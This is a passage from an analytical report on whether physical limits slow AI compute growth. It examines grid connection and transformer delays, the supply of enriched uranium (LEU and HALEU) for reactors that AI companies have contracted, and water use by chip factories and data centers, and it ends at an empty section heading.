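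Speculative requests make the queue longer. By April 2026, the main Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, although the highest demand it had ever served was about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of data center requests in Texas unlikely to lead to real projects. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Texas, Germany and the United Kingdom now give priority to projects that are ready to build.

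### When the transformer is the last thing to arrive

Developers and utilities can do much of this work in parallel, so the slowest step sets the opening date. Song and colleagues give 18 to 36 months for building a data center and 5 to 10 years for the grid operator's work. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* that new transmission lines alone take four to eight years in rich countries.

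In northern Virginia, the world's largest data center hub, a project takes about seven years from planning to grid connection. The average wait for a power transformer in 2025 was about two and a half years, so one ordered on the first day would arrive about four and a half years before it was needed. Projects also take seven years to connect in London and Frankfurt, and ten in Tokyo and Amsterdam. In Dallas they take two and a half years, about as long as the transformer, so a late delivery there could delay the opening.

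The order date matters as much as the lead time. If a utility waits for a signed agreement before it orders a transformer, 34 months of studies and 128 weeks of manufacturing add up to more than five years. If it orders at the time of the request, the transformer arrives before the agreement is ready, which saves almost two and a half years if no other upgrade takes longer. A long lead time delays buyers who order late, but it doesn't reduce how many transformers factories deliver each year.

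Sometimes the grid has too few power plants. In 2025, PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from Chicago to New Jersey, could not buy enough future generating capacity to cover projected demand. Extra transformers at a data center would not have eased that shortage.

### Chips and buildings without power

The best-known report of idle chips comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. He said on a podcast in November 2025 that the company's biggest problem was finishing buildings quickly near a power supply. Otherwise, he said, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory". He added that he already had this problem and lacked "warm shells to plug into" (Redmond, 2025), meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for computers.

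TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* left out Nadella's "may" in its text and reported that Microsoft had such chips. That is a fair reading of his full remark, but he didn't say how many chips were waiting, where they were or for how long, and he didn't mention transformers. Microsoft was partly responsible for its shortage, because it had paused much of its data center construction about a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. It also slowed its commitments to OpenAI, which signed large contracts with Oracle, Amazon, Google and others.

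Two empty data centers in Santa Clara, California, are a clearer case of waiting for the grid. *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) lists their capacity as 48 MW each. Digital Realty applied to build one in 2019, and Stack Infrastructure sought approval for the other in 2021. The city's utility does not expect to finish a $450 million system upgrade until 2028.

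However, the Digital Realty building held no computing equipment, according to Government Technology, so no chips were idle. The company spends 20% to 25% of a data center's construction cost on the shell. At the company's average American cost of $13.3 million per megawatt, the empty building tied up perhaps $130 million to $160 million, which is small compared with the cost of filling it with AI chips. A company spokesman said it is sometimes early because it wants to avoid delays.

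These buildings also matter little to frontier training. Together they would use 96 MW, less than 0.5% of what SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add in 2026. They were meant for cloud customers who need computers nearby, whereas AI developers can train models in places with more power.

### Where the claim about half of data centers came from

In *Data center outlook*, Olivia Wang (2026) estimated on February 24 that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due in 2026 could be late. Her employer, the research firm Sightline Climate, was tracking 16 GW of projects worldwide that were due to open that year, of which only 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was delayed.

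Wang inferred the delays from the projects' stage and the previous year's record, without counting late transformers. In Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*, she said delays were most common among smaller and newer companies. The article listed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition as causes but did not estimate how much each contributed. Sightline had found only nine cancellations.

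Bloomberg used Sightline's forecast of late projects on April 1 in an article about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Semafor then summarized the article as showing that nearly half of the year's projects would probably be delayed or canceled, and blamed a shortage of electrical equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* stated the forecast as fact in its headline, though its text still described a projection.

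Even Wang's forecast implied growth. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 GW opened in 2025. If half of the 16 GW were late, the remaining 8 GW would be about a third more than that. Wang also told Axios that 2026 was on track for a record.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that her count of construction was also far too low. They found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. Their forecast of how much capacity the big American cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% over the previous six months. SemiAnalysis sells data that competes with Sightline's, but it checks construction with satellite images, which are better evidence than announced opening dates.

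The delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues examined had several causes. The first 50 MW of a Nebius data center in New Jersey took 10 to 11 months instead of the planned four. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months, and installing and testing equipment accounted for the rest of the delay. At Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, the causes included permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed, which is a different problem from a long wait for a new one.

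Any estimate of this kind depends largely on which projects it counts. The American Public Power Association, citing Wood Mackenzie, reports that about 600 GW of planned American projects are still looking for power, but that total capacity is expected to reach only 110 GW by 2030. Most of the 600 GW will be built late or not at all, however many transformers factories produce.

### Ways to get connected sooner

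Large AI companies now order transformers while still planning a project. Some developers pay extra for production slots before they have chosen a site. A company that uses one standard design for many data centers can order in bulk and send each transformer to whichever site is ready first. Prefabricated electrical rooms serve a similar purpose and need fewer skilled workers on site.

The United States imported about 80% of its large transformers in 2025, according to Behr. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that American companies increasingly buy from Chinese manufacturers, sometimes through brokers, and that xAI probably uses equipment from the Chinese company Sieyuan. Tariffs raise the price, but AI companies can afford it. Restrictions on Chinese parts would be a bigger obstacle. Other buyers refurbish old transformers to use until new ones arrive.

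Some data centers can connect before the grid has enough capacity for their full demand if they agree to use less power at peak times. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that the American grid could take 76 GW of new demand without expansion if users accepted curtailment of 0.25%.

Wu and colleagues modeled three data centers on a standard test network for every hour of a year. With fixed demand, a few congested hours limited the network to 4,635 MW of data centers. Delaying jobs that were not urgent raised this limit by 21%, and moving users' requests between the sites raised it by 5%. Doing both raised it by 34%, to 6,232 MW. These figures come from a simulation. A company that pauses its chips for a few hours a year loses some computing, but much less than it would lose by waiting years for a new line.

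Developers can also generate power on site or move the project. The large cloud companies hold land in many places and go ahead at whichever sites get power and permits first. Some firms now sell or lease land that already has a grid connection.

### Whether a late data center means less compute

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data center capacity planned worldwide through 2030. For *Energy and AI* (2025), IEA analysts compared the locations of planned data centers with local congestion, grid policies and connection times, then built scenarios for how many would be late. The estimate covers connection delays in general, so transformers could account for only part of it.

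A delayed data center doesn't necessarily reduce the world's compute, because its owner can run the chips at another site or leave them for another company to buy. World compute falls only when the whole industry runs out of data centers with power, so that chips go unused or manufacturers make fewer of them. A delay can still hurt one developer's frontier training and help a competitor.

OpenAI and Oracle, for example, dropped a plan to expand OpenAI's Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2 GW because of financing disputes and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs. Their agreement for 4.5 GW elsewhere did not change, and Meta quickly showed interest in the space, according to Sightline Climate's *OpenAI's Texas pullback*. Someone counting canceled projects would record a loss of 0.8 GW, although the world's compute might not fall.

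If nobody could move the chips, losing 20% of the expected growth in electricity use would delay compute growth by roughly two to four months. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. Without 20% of that growth, use in 2030 would be 2.6 times the 2025 level, a shortfall of 13%. That is a delay of about two months if compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in 2026, or about four months if growth has slowed to 50% a year by then.

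The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, contains some evidence that physical limits are already holding AI back. The largest technology companies expected to increase their investment by 75% in 2026, but the IEA barely changed its projection of data centers' electricity use in 2030, explaining that bottlenecks had made faster near-term growth less likely. With unlimited power and equipment, companies might have built more than they did, even in a record year.

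It is unclear how much of that lost growth the grid caused. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, lists transformers, grid connections and transmission lines as bottlenecks, alongside memory and advanced packaging. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last through at least the end of 2027. As long as memory limits the number of AI chips, a faster grid connection mainly changes where those chips run.

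## Enriched uranium for reactors that would power data centers

AI companies have signed agreements for several gigawatts of nuclear power, and many of the reactors they have chosen need a fuel that the United States barely produces. A lack of this fuel has already delayed one reactor, in Wyoming, according to its developer. The shortage has not reduced the compute available to AI companies so far, because none of them was counting on a reactor of this kind before 2030.

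### From the mine to the reactor

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors split to release energy, and most reactors need a higher concentration. *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditing agency, GAO, describes how producers raise the concentration. Mines sell uranium as a solid oxide. A conversion plant combines it with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules move toward the wall and the lighter ones, which contain uranium-235, collect near the center. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so the gas passes through a series of them. Another plant turns the enriched gas back into a solid, which a factory makes into fuel.

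Existing American reactors run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains up to 5% uranium-235. Many new designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains 5% to 20%. According to the Department of Energy, HALEU allows smaller reactors with longer operating cycles. Producers make HALEU by enriching LEU further, which uses centrifuges that could otherwise make LEU. GAO cites an estimate that making 25 metric tons of HALEU a year would use about 20% of existing American LEU enrichment capacity.

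### What AI companies have agreed to buy

Restarted and existing plants use LEU, while the new designs that Google, Amazon and Meta have backed use HALEU. In the table below, Microsoft's figures come from *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The size of Oklo's campus comes from World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (2026), and the other figures come from company announcements between 2024 and January 2026. The dates are the companies' original targets.

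| Buyer | Power source | Capacity | Fuel | First power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | LEU | 2028 |
| Google | Restart of Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | LEU | 2029 |
| Google | New Kairos Power reactors | 500 MW | HALEU | 2030 |
| Amazon | Existing Susquehanna plant, Pennsylvania | 1,920 MW | LEU | Already running |
| Amazon | New X-energy reactors, Washington State | 320 MW | HALEU | Early 2030s |
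| Meta | Existing Clinton plant, Illinois | 1,121 MW | LEU | Already running |
| Meta | Existing Vistra plants, Ohio | 2,176 MW | LEU | Already running |
| Meta | Upgrades to Vistra plants, Ohio and Pennsylvania | 433 MW | LEU | Early 2030s |
| Meta | Up to eight new TerraPower reactors | 2,800 MW | HALEU | 2032 |
| Meta | New Oklo reactors, Ohio | 1,200 MW | HALEU | 2030 |

Only the two restarts would add power before 2030, about 1.5 GW in total. CSIS reports that more than 80 GW of data center capacity could open in the United States by 2030, so the restarts would power less than 2% of it. Adding the existing plants raises the share to about 8%, but those plants already supply other customers, who would need to find power elsewhere. None of these plants needs HALEU.

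A HALEU reactor could conceivably power some AI chips sooner. Under a 2025 executive order, the Energy Department must prioritize getting an advanced reactor running by November 2027, to power AI infrastructure or meet another critical need. Even if the department succeeds, one demonstration reactor would hardly change the total power available for AI.

### Ordinary fuel after the ban on Russian uranium

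A Russian company has about 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and Russia supplied about 20% of the low-enriched uranium (LEU) that the United States needed in 2024. Congress banned imports of Russian LEU starting in August 2024 but let the Energy Department grant waivers until the end of 2027. Centrus Energy, an American company that resells Russian uranium and is expanding its own enrichment plant, has waivers for its 2026 and 2027 deliveries (Centrus Energy, 2025). Russia restricted its exports to the United States in November 2024 but allowed shipments under individual licenses. American reactors may therefore not lose all of their Russian supply until 2028.

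Companies sell enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort needed to raise the concentration of uranium-235. American reactors need about 15 million SWU a year, so Russia's share is about 3 million. Urenco USA, which runs the country's only commercial LEU enrichment plant, is adding 0.7 million by early 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus's HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026). It also plans to expand the plant by about 50%. The plant meets about a third of American needs, so the expansion would add roughly 2.5 million SWU, enough to replace the rest of the Russian supply.

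The larger expansion will probably come too late for 2028. According to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study cited by GAO, it is unlikely that American enrichment could replace Russia's by then. The French company Orano, which won $900 million from the Energy Department in January 2026, expects to start enriching uranium in Tennessee in the 2030s. Urenco plans to double the capacity of its Dutch plant by 2030.

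TipRanks quoted the chief executive of Centrus, which sells enrichment, as saying that enrichment prices were near historic highs in November 2025. Growing demand could explain high prices just as well as the ban could. If fuel does run short in 2028, Microsoft's restarted reactor will need fuel during the shortage. But the two restarts would add only about 2% to a fleet of 96 reactors, and AI companies could probably help their suppliers outbid other utilities.

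### HALEU supply and the first reactors

Only Russia and China can produce high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) on a large scale. Centrus makes about 0.9 tons a year with 16 centrifuges in Piketon, Ohio. The company says it had produced more than 1.9 tons in total by mid-June 2026. However, the International Panel on Fissile Materials considered it unclear whether the most recent ton had been produced yet (*Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy*, 2026). The Energy Department gets most of its HALEU by diluting highly enriched uranium from government stocks.

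The table compares this supply with what the first reactors need. The estimates for the first TerraPower and X-energy plants come from Third Way's *How Much Does It Cost to Develop New Nuclear Fuel Capacity?*, another think tank paper.

| | HALEU, metric tons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Government supply by the end of 2028 | 21.2 | GAO |
| Government supply by the end of 2030 | 23.4 | GAO |
| Starting the first TerraPower and X-energy plants | 21 | Third Way |
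| Running those plants | about 15 a year | Third Way |
| Centrus's planned capacity, starting to open in 2029 | 12 a year | Nuclear News |
| Urenco's planned British plant, early 2030s | 10 a year | GAO |
| US commercial demand in 2035 | 50 a year | GAO |

The government expects to have just enough HALEU to start the first two plants, but it has promised some of that fuel to others. Fifteen companies asked for HALEU, and the Department of Energy made conditional commitments to eight of them in 2025. In July 2026 it added NASA, which wants the fuel for a nuclear-powered rocket to Mars, according to Nuclear News' *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU* (2026). Congress told the department to try to make 21 tons available by June 2026, according to International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy makes additional HALEU commitments* (2025), but the department now expects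 to reach that amount about two and a half years late.

Once running, the two plants would need more HALEU each year than Centrus plans to make. Urenco could supply some of the difference. E&E News reports that Urenco plans to make 27 tons a year at its British plant, far above GAO's figure. General Matter, an American startup, also won $900 million from the Energy Department to build HALEU capacity.

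Shortfalls like these depend on how many reactors companies finish. In 2021 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, estimated from a survey of developers that they would need 125 tons of HALEU by 2025. American production fell far short of that, but no commercial reactor sat idle for lack of HALEU, because nobody had finished building one that used it. Enrichment companies hesitate to expand without firm orders, and investors are reluctant to fund reactors that may have no fuel.

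Meta may help break this deadlock by paying Oklo in advance for electricity, which helps Oklo pay Centrus in advance for HALEU. Deliveries should begin in 2029 and will fuel up to five reactors in Ohio for several years. Centrus now has $5.4 billion in customer contracts and commitments for LEU and HALEU. In October 2026 it shipped the first new centrifuge for its expansion, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026).

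HALEU also comes from smaller sources. Oklo's first reactor, in Idaho, will use uranium that the government recovered from the fuel of an experimental reactor, and the Energy Department has imported 1.7 tons of HALEU from Japan. Electricity buyers, including data center owners, can also avoid HALEU by choosing gas or a reactor that runs on LEU. NuScale and Rolls-Royce sell such reactor designs, as Data Center Dynamics points out.

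### TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming

TerraPower planned to open a 345 MW reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 2028. Its first fuel was supposed to come from Russia, according to GeekWire, but the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended that plan. In April, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2022), an American think tank, warned that new enrichment plants in the United States could not fully meet the demand for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) through 2027. On December 14, 2022, TerraPower announced that the reactor would open at least two years late because no American or allied producer would have enough fuel in time (S&P Global, 2022).

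The warning was correct, and it came about six years before the reactor was due to open. It is less clear whether fuel caused the whole delay. When TerraPower announced the delay, it still expected to start construction in 2023. *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the company held a ground-breaking ceremony in June 2024 and announced the official start of construction in April 2026. In September 2026, TerraPower expected to open the plant in 2031, according to *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026).

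The original and current schedules both allow about five years between the start of construction and the opening, so the late start could account for the entire three-year delay. Even if the fuel had arrived in time for 2028, the reactor would probably still have been unfinished.

The fuel shortage may have contributed to the late start, since a developer without fuel has less reason to hurry and may find it harder to raise money. But in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Expert Statement on Delay of Natrium Nuclear Reactor* (2022), Edwin Lyman called the original timetable "far too optimistic" and mentioned other possible gaps in the supply chain, and the construction record since then supports him.

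TerraPower's date could slip again. Its main contractor, Bechtel, is leaving the project, although TerraPower says this won't affect the schedule. The company has a conditional commitment for government HALEU, so fuel could still delay the reactor if construction stays on time but the government supplies the HALEU late.

The delay had not reduced AI compute by the end of 2026, because the reactor would not have produced electricity before 2028 anyway. TerraPower also designed the project to supply the grid, and its agreement with Meta, made years later, covers other reactors. If an AI company had planned to use all 345 MW in 2028 and could find no other power, the loss would equal about 0.4% of the 80 GW of data centers that CSIS thought possible by 2030. At the 2026 growth rate, losing 0.4% of compute would delay progress by about two days.

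### Why uranium could matter in the 2030s

Nuclear power could become much more important in the mid-2030s, when CSIS expects new reactor designs to start contributing significantly. CSIS also expects coal plants to close faster from about then. About 130 GW of American coal capacity was already at least 40 years old in 2024, and utilities generally have to replace a closing plant's output before they can serve new customers. Data centers would then compete for power with customers who had relied on coal plants. If reactors were ready but had no fuel, nobody could fix the shortage quickly, because enrichment plants take years to build.

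Such a shortage is possible under current plans. By GAO's figures, Centrus and Urenco together plan to produce about 22 tons of HALEU a year, less than half of the projected American demand in 2035. General Matter could add to that supply, and Centrus says it can keep expanding if customers want it to. The demand projection could also be as inflated as the one from 2021.

A shortage of LEU would do more damage because it would threaten reactors that are already running. The US Energy Information Administration expects American utilities' uranium supply gap to total 184 million pounds over the next decade, more than three years of consumption, according to *US nuclear plants face widening uranium supply gap, EIA warns*. Part of the gap comes from purchases that utilities have postponed because of high prices, so it doesn't mean that reactors will run out of uranium. Large-scale HALEU production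 would increase demand for LEU, its raw material.

The agreements signed so far put a rough limit on how much a HALEU shortage could slow AI. The reactors in the table that need HALEU total about 4.8 GW. If none of them had opened by 2035 and nothing replaced them, the loss would equal 6% of the 80 GW that could open by 2030, and a smaller share of whatever the United States has built by 2035. If compute was then growing by 50% a year, a 6% loss would set it back about two months. The delay would be longer if AI companies came to depend on HALEU for far more power than they have agreed to buy.

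HALEU news, such as a delay at an enrichment plant, should therefore affect only forecasts that place major AI milestones in the mid-2030s or later and assume that nuclear power will support much of the growth in compute until then. For those forecasts, a finished reactor that lacks fuel would be much stronger evidence than a gap between planned production and projected demand.

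## Water for chip factories and data centers

Water is cheap but expensive to move, so plentiful supply in one river basin rarely relieves a shortage in another. Chip factories need very pure water to rinse wafers, and many data centers evaporate water to cool their chips. Water shortages at either have not clearly reduced the world's AI compute. In Taiwan's 2021 drought, the government protected chipmakers by cutting off water to farmers, and a data center without enough water can usually use more electricity for cooling instead. Local opposition, in which water is one complaint among several, may become a bigger obstacle than the water supply.

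### Rinsing wafers

Chip factories rinse chemicals off a wafer many times as they build up its layers. The water must be extremely pure because contaminants can damage the transistors (Barrett 2021, *Taiwan’s drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use*). Factories can reuse this rinse water in their cooling towers, which tolerate dirtier water. TSMC aims to use each drop about 3.5 times.

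TSMC used 153 liters of water per wafer for each layer in 2025, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. At that rate, a hypothetical wafer with 70 layers would need almost 11 cubic meters. TSMC's Taiwanese factories took about 300,000 cubic meters of tap water a day, including 14.8% of the regional supply in Hsinchu and 12.4% in Tainan.

### Taiwan's drought in 2021

Typhoons normally fill Taiwan's reservoirs, but in 2020, for the first time since 1964, none made landfall during the rainy season. Reservoirs fell below 5% of capacity, according to Interconnected Risks' *Taiwan drought*.

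The government cut farms' water the most. It stopped irrigation on 183,000 acres, about a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated land, and compensated the farmers (The Japan Times, 2021). A Morningstar analyst told Barrett that farms use 70% of the island's water and the chip industry 10%. If the idled land normally used a typical amount of water per acre, stopping its irrigation freed about 14% of Taiwan's normal water use, more than the chip industry uses.

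Chipmakers faced milder restrictions. From April 6, companies in Taichung's two main science parks received 15% less water, while non-industrial users in the area had none for two days a week, according to South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip makers’ water supplies cut as drought threatens island’s reserves*. DW reported that the government planned a 17% cut for the Hsinchu and Taichung parks if no rain came by June 1. TSMC brought in water by tanker truck. Micron said finding other water sources and speeding up conservation would raise its costs, according to Bangkok Post's *Taiwan drought threatens to make chip shortage worse*.

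TSMC said repeatedly between February and May that the drought had not affected production. Its revenue rose 24.9% in dollars to a record in 2021, and its Taiwanese factories used 76 million cubic meters of tap water that year, about a fifth more than in 2019. These annual totals support TSMC's statements, since they could hide a brief interruption but probably not a serious one.

TSMC estimated that a drought every ten years could reduce its annual revenue by an average of 0.7% to 1.1%, according to the Taipei Times (2021). If that is an average over the whole decade, revenue would fall by 7% to 11% in the drought year. Even if that left the world's AI compute 11% below its expected path, it would be only about six weeks behind at the 2026 growth rate.

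### What TSMC changed afterwards

In 2022 TSMC opened Taiwan's first private plant for reclaimed water, which is wastewater treated for reuse. Two other plants began supplying TSMC's Tainan factories in 2022 and 2023. By 2025 reclaimed water met 18% of its Taiwanese factories' water needs. That year the company also signed contracts for 136,000 cubic meters a day of desalinated seawater, about 45% of its current tap water use in Taiwan.

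TSMC's demand for water has grown faster than these new supplies. Its Taiwanese factories used 43% more tap water in 2025 than in 2021. In Hsinchu, its share of the water from the two local reservoirs rose from just over 10% in 2019 to almost 15%. Until the desalinated water arrives, the government would have to take more water from other users to keep the factories running through another drought like the one in 2021. It would probably do so, because chips are now even more important to Taiwan's economy.

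### How data centers get rid of heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Air or a sealed loop of liquid carries the heat away from the chip without consuming water. A second system then releases the heat outdoors, and its design determines how much water the data center needs.

An evaporative cooling tower exposes warm water to moving air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, which cools the rest. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators regularly drain some and replace it. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they take in.

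A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Hot liquid circulates through pipes in a closed loop while fans blow outdoor air over them. After the initial filling, the cooler needs almost no water, according to *Estimating data center water use* (2026). But it works poorly in hot weather, when the site needs more power for fans and refrigeration. Some operators spray water into the incoming air on hot days to reduce this extra power use.

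The term "closed loop" can therefore be misleading. Meta's campus in Indiana recirculates the liquid that cools its servers, but on the hottest days it releases the heat outdoors by evaporating water. The campus needs up to 8 million gallons (30,000 cubic meters) of water a day, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026).

Data centers can also run cooling towers on reclaimed wastewater, which leaves more drinking water for the city but doesn't reduce evaporation. To do this, a data center needs a treatment plant nearby and a separate pipeline. Most American data centers still use drinking water.

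### Trading water for electricity

Operators measure cooling water in liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by the computers. Computers that draw 1 GW all year use 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, their site would evaporate about 43,000 cubic meters of water a day, about twice what an average chip factory uses. The site would have to take in about 58,000 cubic meters a day to evaporate that much.

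Most companies use less than 1.8 liters. Han and colleagues collected 2024 data for 12 large American operators, which together averaged 0.57 liters. The table also includes a hybrid system that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory tested for two years. The system used a dry cooler when the weather allowed and evaporation the rest of the time.

| Cooling for 1 GW of computers | Liters per kWh | Evaporation, cubic meters a day | Extra power, yearly average |
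|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative towers, assumed rate | 1.8 | 43,000 | None |
| Average of 12 operators, 2024 | 0.57 | 14,000 | Varies |
| Hybrid system | 0.70 | 17,000 | Little or none |
| Closed loop with dry coolers | About 0 | About 0 | 70–110 MW |

The estimate of the extra power needed for dry cooling comes from two Nevada data centers owned by the same company. One relies mainly on dry cooling and uses 6.4% to 10.2% more electricity for the same computing than the other, which relies heavily on evaporation. If a site with evaporative towers uses 1.1 GW in total, dry cooling adds 70 to 110 MW. At Houston's price of 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $34 million to $54 million a year. A 1 GW site would lose about as much from a one-day delay, based on the earlier estimate of $16 billion for a year of lost compute.

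Where the grid connection is already full, getting the extra power for dry cooling is a bigger problem than paying for it. Judging by the Nevada figures, a site with a fixed power supply could run 6% to 9% fewer chips with dry cooling. The loss could be larger on hot days. Han and colleagues cite company statements that evaporative cooling reduces summer electricity demand by 25% to 35%, while *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* applies the same range only to the power used for cooling. If the range applies to the whole site's demand, a dry-cooled site with no spare power would have to switch off 25% to 35% of its chips on the hottest days. The problem is somewhat smaller for AI chips, because liquid-cooled servers can run warmer than ordinary ones.

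Dry cooling also moves some water use to power plants because it takes more electricity. Hager (2026), in *Arizona data centers drive up water demand*, found that AI data centers around Phoenix use relatively little water on site, but generating their electricity takes a lot. In the 1 GW example, the extra electricity would cancel the water saving only if power plants evaporated 16 to 26 liters per kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times the rate assumed for the data center. But *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) concludes that dry cooling can still do more harm than good if the extra electricity comes from a region where water is very scarce, because each liter used there matters more.

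### The hottest day of the year

Data centers' water use is small compared with national totals. Han and colleagues project that American data centers will take 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030 if they use as much water per kilowatt-hour as in 2024. That would be 0.6% to 1.1% of what public water systems withdraw.

But utilities have to build pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, and a data center's peak water use is often six times its average. On that basis, data centers would need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030, compared with the roughly 1,000 million gallons a day that New York City uses. If the industry cut its water use per kilowatt-hour by 10% a year, the need would fall to between 227 and 604 million gallons a day.

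AI companies can afford to build the water systems. Han and colleagues value the new capacity at roughly $10 billion, or $58 billion at most, and one company has already committed up to $400 million for water systems near its Louisiana data centers. But the work is slow. Indiana's project to supply the district around Meta's campus will take about six years, and the campus may not reach full capacity until its water arrives in 2031. A water official in Newton County, Georgia, replied "we just don't have the water" when a data center asked for 6 million gallons a day.

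The Indiana campus is the clearest case of water limiting a large AI site, but it may lose little compute. The campus needs evaporative cooling only on the hottest days, so a water shortage should not stop it from running most of its chips for the rest of the year. Meta could also install more dry cooling if it could get the power.

Han and colleagues call water capacity an emerging bottleneck for data centers, but their data show that companies can largely avoid it. Three of the five largest cloud companies in the sample evaporated less than 0.4 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. Cooling with less water usually takes more electricity, so a water shortage is likely to increase most new sites' demand for power, which is already scarce.

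### Tucson's Project Blue

In 2025 the developer Beale Infrastructure wanted Tucson, Arizona, to annex a 290-acre site and supply a data center campus there with water. The campus would have used drinking water for two years and then reclaimed water from an 18-mile pipeline that Beale would pay for, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Beale also promised to replace more water than the campus consumed. Many residents opposed the project, which would have been the largest customer of both the city's water utility and its electric company.

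The city council unanimously rejected the plan on August 6, 2025, and soon after passed new rules for large water users, as KJZZ's *After ousting Project Blue, Tucson adopts new city regulations* (2025) reported. The vote also ended Beale's plans to expand the reclaimed water system. Beale kept the site, which lies outside the city limits, and switched to a closed loop with air cooling.

By December 2026 the campus was under construction, and Beale said the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that the campus's wells have permits for 96 acre-feet (118,000 cubic meters) a year. At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, that could cool only 7.5 MW of computers by evaporation. The council's refusal kept the project from using city water but did not stop it, although the new design will need more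 electricity.

Other refusals in the region were more final. In August 2026 the Pinal County Board of Supervisors voted 4–1 against rezoning land for a data center called La Osa (Graziano, 2026, *Arizona county rejects proposed La Osa data center*). But in November SpaceX proposed a data center in Cochise County that would be Arizona's largest (Migoya, 2026, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*). The proposal suggests that local refusals have not driven AI companies out of southern Arizona, though it is not a replacement for La Osa.

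### When voters object

Public anger about water depends on more than how much a data center would use. In September 2026, researchers said data centers were not responsible for Arizona's Colorado River shortage, according to Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026). Later that month, Pima County, where Project Blue is under construction, narrowly passed a 120-day moratorium on data center projects. The county gave public health and the need to revise zoning rules as its reasons, according to Cree's *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium* (2026).

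On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers. Only one town sided with the developers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills and air pollution as well as water (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). Dry cooling addresses the complaint about water but may worsen the one about bills, because it uses more electricity.

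McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 results against data centers in the year to November 13. This count overstates national opposition because measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organized. It also gives little indication of how many gigawatts the votes blocked. For example, two December measures in Clarksville, Arkansas, concerned up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center and did not directly decide whether the developer could build it.

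Developers have many other places to build. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) modeled more than 4,000 regions worldwide and compared their power, water, land and internet connections. They expect 10% to 15% of data centers to be waiting for a grid connection in 2030 if companies keep building in the usual places. Choosing better sites could bring more than 95% of that delayed capacity online.

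This result is probably too optimistic about what happens after a local refusal. The model limits each region's annual water use, so it misses shortages on the hottest days, and it leaves out local opposition. The areas it favors include the Arabian Peninsula, where Iran attacked Qatar's gas plants in 2026.

Moving a project also takes time, especially if the rejected site already had a grid connection and the developer has to join another queue for one. If refusals delayed a tenth of one year's new compute worldwide by a year, total compute would fall a little over three weeks behind at the 2026 growth rate. The American votes would have to block a much larger share of American projects to have that effect, because they don't affect construction elsewhere.

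The November votes are too recent to have reduced compute. A data center takes roughly one to three years to build, so most of the sites voters rejected could not have opened before 2028. For now, the votes are better evidence that data centers will move than that the world will build fewer of them. That would change if whole states refused data centers, or if developers canceled rejected projects instead of moving or redesigning them.

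## What forecasters said about physical limits, and what happened

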